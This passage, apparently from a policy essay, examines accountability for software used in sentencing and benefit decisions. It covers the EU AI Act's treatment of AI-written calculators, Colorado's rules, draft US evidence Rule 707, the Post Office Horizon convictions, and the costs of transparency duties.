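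It may also matter whether an official forms a judgement before seeing a program's output. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would presume that software influenced a decision if, among other things, the decision agreed with its output. An organisation could rebut this by showing that the official had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses agreement with influence, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer as an accurate program. Recording the judgement first would address that objection. In a sentencing case, a probation officer could work out the range from the manual before opening the calculator, and then investigate any difference. This would take up some of the time that the calculator saves, so a court might do it only for a random sample of cases and for those near a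 threshold.

### Testing duties, and whether an AI-written program counts as AI

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the organisations that supply and use "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and AI that helps judges interpret the law or apply it to the facts of a case. Suppliers must manage risks, document the design and tests, build in automatic logs, meet an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so readers who rely on them may need to check the date in the amended text.

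If a European court had used the faulty calculator and the duties had applied, the tests might have caught the renumbered paragraph before the defendant's case. If they hadn't, the log would have recorded the four-level increase. For many high-risk decisions, the act also gives the people affected a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the technical documents go to regulators, who can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient.

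The supplier could argue that the calculator is not high-risk because it performs only a "narrow procedural task", which the act exempts. Adding up offence levels is narrow, but the total has a large effect on the sentence. The supplier could also make the more basic argument that the calculator isn't an AI system.

The act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. Recital 12, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the definition, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A natural person is a human being, not a company. A traditional guideline calculator fits that exclusion well. Whether an AI-written calculator also fits depends on what it means to define a rule.

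On one view, the officials who wrote the sentencing guidelines defined the rules, and the language model only translated them into code. The finished calculator applies the same fixed steps to every defendant, infers nothing, and runs without the model. If a human programmer and a model produced identical files, it would be odd for the law to regulate only one of them, since both files would make the same mistakes.

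The other view rests on the word "solely". When a model turns an ambiguous "and" into code, it selects one of two possible rules. If nobody notices, no natural person has defined the rule that the program applies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also allow for inference while a system is being built. In machine learning, for example, a training procedure derives a rule from data and then stops running. A language model that derives code from a statute does something similar.

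The comparison with machine learning weakens the argument that the calculator is exempt because the model no longer runs. But the calculator still differs from a machine-learning system because people can read its rules, compare them with the guidelines, and adopt or change each one. If named officials have done this, it is reasonable to say that people defined the rules, just as a minister defines a regulation that a civil servant drafted. That claim is much weaker if an agency installs the model's code without reading it. Even if the recital's exclusion doesn't apply, the act might not cover the program, which must still meet the definition of an AI system.

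The same uncertainty affected Colorado's 2024 act. The legislature's staff had assumed that it would not reach existing state systems, because people had programmed legal requirements "into a defined algorithm". That reasoning doesn't say what happens when a model does the programming. Definitions based on what software does avoid the problem:

| Policy | Calculator written by people | Same calculator written by a language model |
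|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered if a federal department uses it for decisions | Covered on the same terms |
| EU AI Act | Normally excluded | Disputed, and stronger case for exclusion if people adopted every rule |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as legislative staff read it | Assumed not covered | Unclear |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Covered if it materially influences a listed decision and isn't an exempt "calculator" | Covered on the same terms |

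Functional definitions make more sense for the person affected, because a wrong sentencing range does the same harm whoever wrote the code. The British and Maryland documents also show how hard it can be to find out who wrote it. Authorship still matters for testing, since a model may produce more code than officials can review. A law could therefore cover every program that influences a sentence or benefit, and require a record of which parts a model wrote and which official approved them.

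### Evidence rules and the Post Office convictions

Courts also have rules about when they may rely on computer output. In August 2025, the committee that oversees the US federal rules of evidence published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the standards for expert evidence to machine output offered without an expert witness, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert evidence. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

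Rule 707 could help a defendant at trial if, for example, prosecutors used an AI system to estimate the weight of drugs from coded messages. It would not help him challenge the guideline range, because the federal rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing. A sentencing judge can consider any information reliable enough to be probably accurate. The calculation itself is a question of law, so his lawyer can dispute it by citing the manual.

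The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act has a similar gap. Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of this bill in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. It would stop owners of forensic software from using trade secrecy to withhold information from defendants in federal criminal cases, and it would have a federal standards agency develop tests for such software. These measures would address many of the complaints about DNA programs. But the bill concerns software that analyses evidence, not guideline calculators, which only apply rules to facts the court has already found.

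Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before then, a 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement because it was hard to satisfy and served little purpose, and Parliament agreed.

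The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. Seema Misra asked for more information about the system before her trial in 2010, but the judge allowed the case to continue, and she went to prison while pregnant.

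In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption and asked for evidence on how to change it.

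The presumption was one cause, and another was the Post Office's failure to meet its duty to disclose what it knew. Each problem made the other worse, because a subpostmaster had to produce evidence that Horizon was faulty, and the best evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall et al., 2020) therefore proposed that the party relying on a system first disclose the system's known faults, error reports, audits and changes. If those records cast doubt on the system, that party would have to prove it reliable.

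This would help the man with the flat in two ways. The list of known faults might already include the renumbered paragraph, since another lawyer could have reported it. And his criminal history probably comes from a database, where a 45-day sentence could appear as 450 days. He can recompute the range from the manual, but to dispute the history itself he needs the original court record or evidence of faults in the database.

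AI-written code strengthens the case against a broad presumption that programs work correctly. A court might once have assumed that a program in long use had been corrected over many years. An agency can now use AI to replace most of a program's code in a week, so the program's age is no longer good evidence that the version behind a particular result has been corrected in this way.

### Cost, security and vendors who leave

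Businesses object that duties like Colorado's are expensive. *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that a low threshold would generate notices for trivial matters and leave less time for people with serious complaints. Crenshaw adds that the state has published no estimate of what businesses would pay. The legislature's staff estimated that the state itself would spend about $56,000 more in the first year, but that figure covers writing the rules, not complying with them.

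A narrower scope could address the first complaint. Few people need a notice about a shift change, and decisions about sentences and benefits are far fewer and have much more at stake. For a rule program, most of the cost of explanations comes once, when programmers make it print its steps, and each extra explanation then costs almost nothing. Human review costs more because someone has to do it each time, though a printed trace should make it quicker. Even the explanation may be expensive for a risk score or a model that makes the decision itself, which gives agencies a reason to choose a rule program where one will do the job.

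The security objections mostly concern details other than the rules themselves. CCIA argues that naming every source of personal data could help people manipulate their information, reveal trade secrets or expose a system to attack. Crenshaw fears that disclosed scores would let outsiders reconstruct a model. These risks are real for a fraud detector, and Colorado's statute protects legally required fraud-prevention programs, but the same objections are weak when applied to a guideline calculator.

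Companies may also refuse to sell software on these terms. CCIA warns that employers could give up automation and return to manual methods, which are less consistent. In Idaho, a transparency law evidently did not end pretrial scoring. More than five years after the law took effect, the Idaho Supreme Court endorsed two pretrial tools in *In Re* (2024), the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment. From January 2025, Idaho courts could consider only approved tools. The order doesn't show whether any company withdrew a better product.

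Governments can also set terms before they buy. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that agencies weigh openness alongside price when they compare bids, and make contracts conditional on sharing information. The essay also criticises the focus on proving to individuals that an agency followed its rules, because this gives the public no say in whether the rules are good. Canada already uses contracts to secure access to software. Its directive requires departments that license proprietary components to keep copies of every version, and to retain the right to test them and let outsiders audit them when necessary.

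An agency has more bargaining power if it can do without the vendor. The tax experiments suggest that it could now use a language model to write much of a calculator in-house. It would then have to pay for what the model can't provide by itself, including agreed interpretations of the law, test cases with known answers, and people to read the changes. If it saved money by skipping these, the man with the flat might receive the full source code of a calculator that nobody in the agency had checked.
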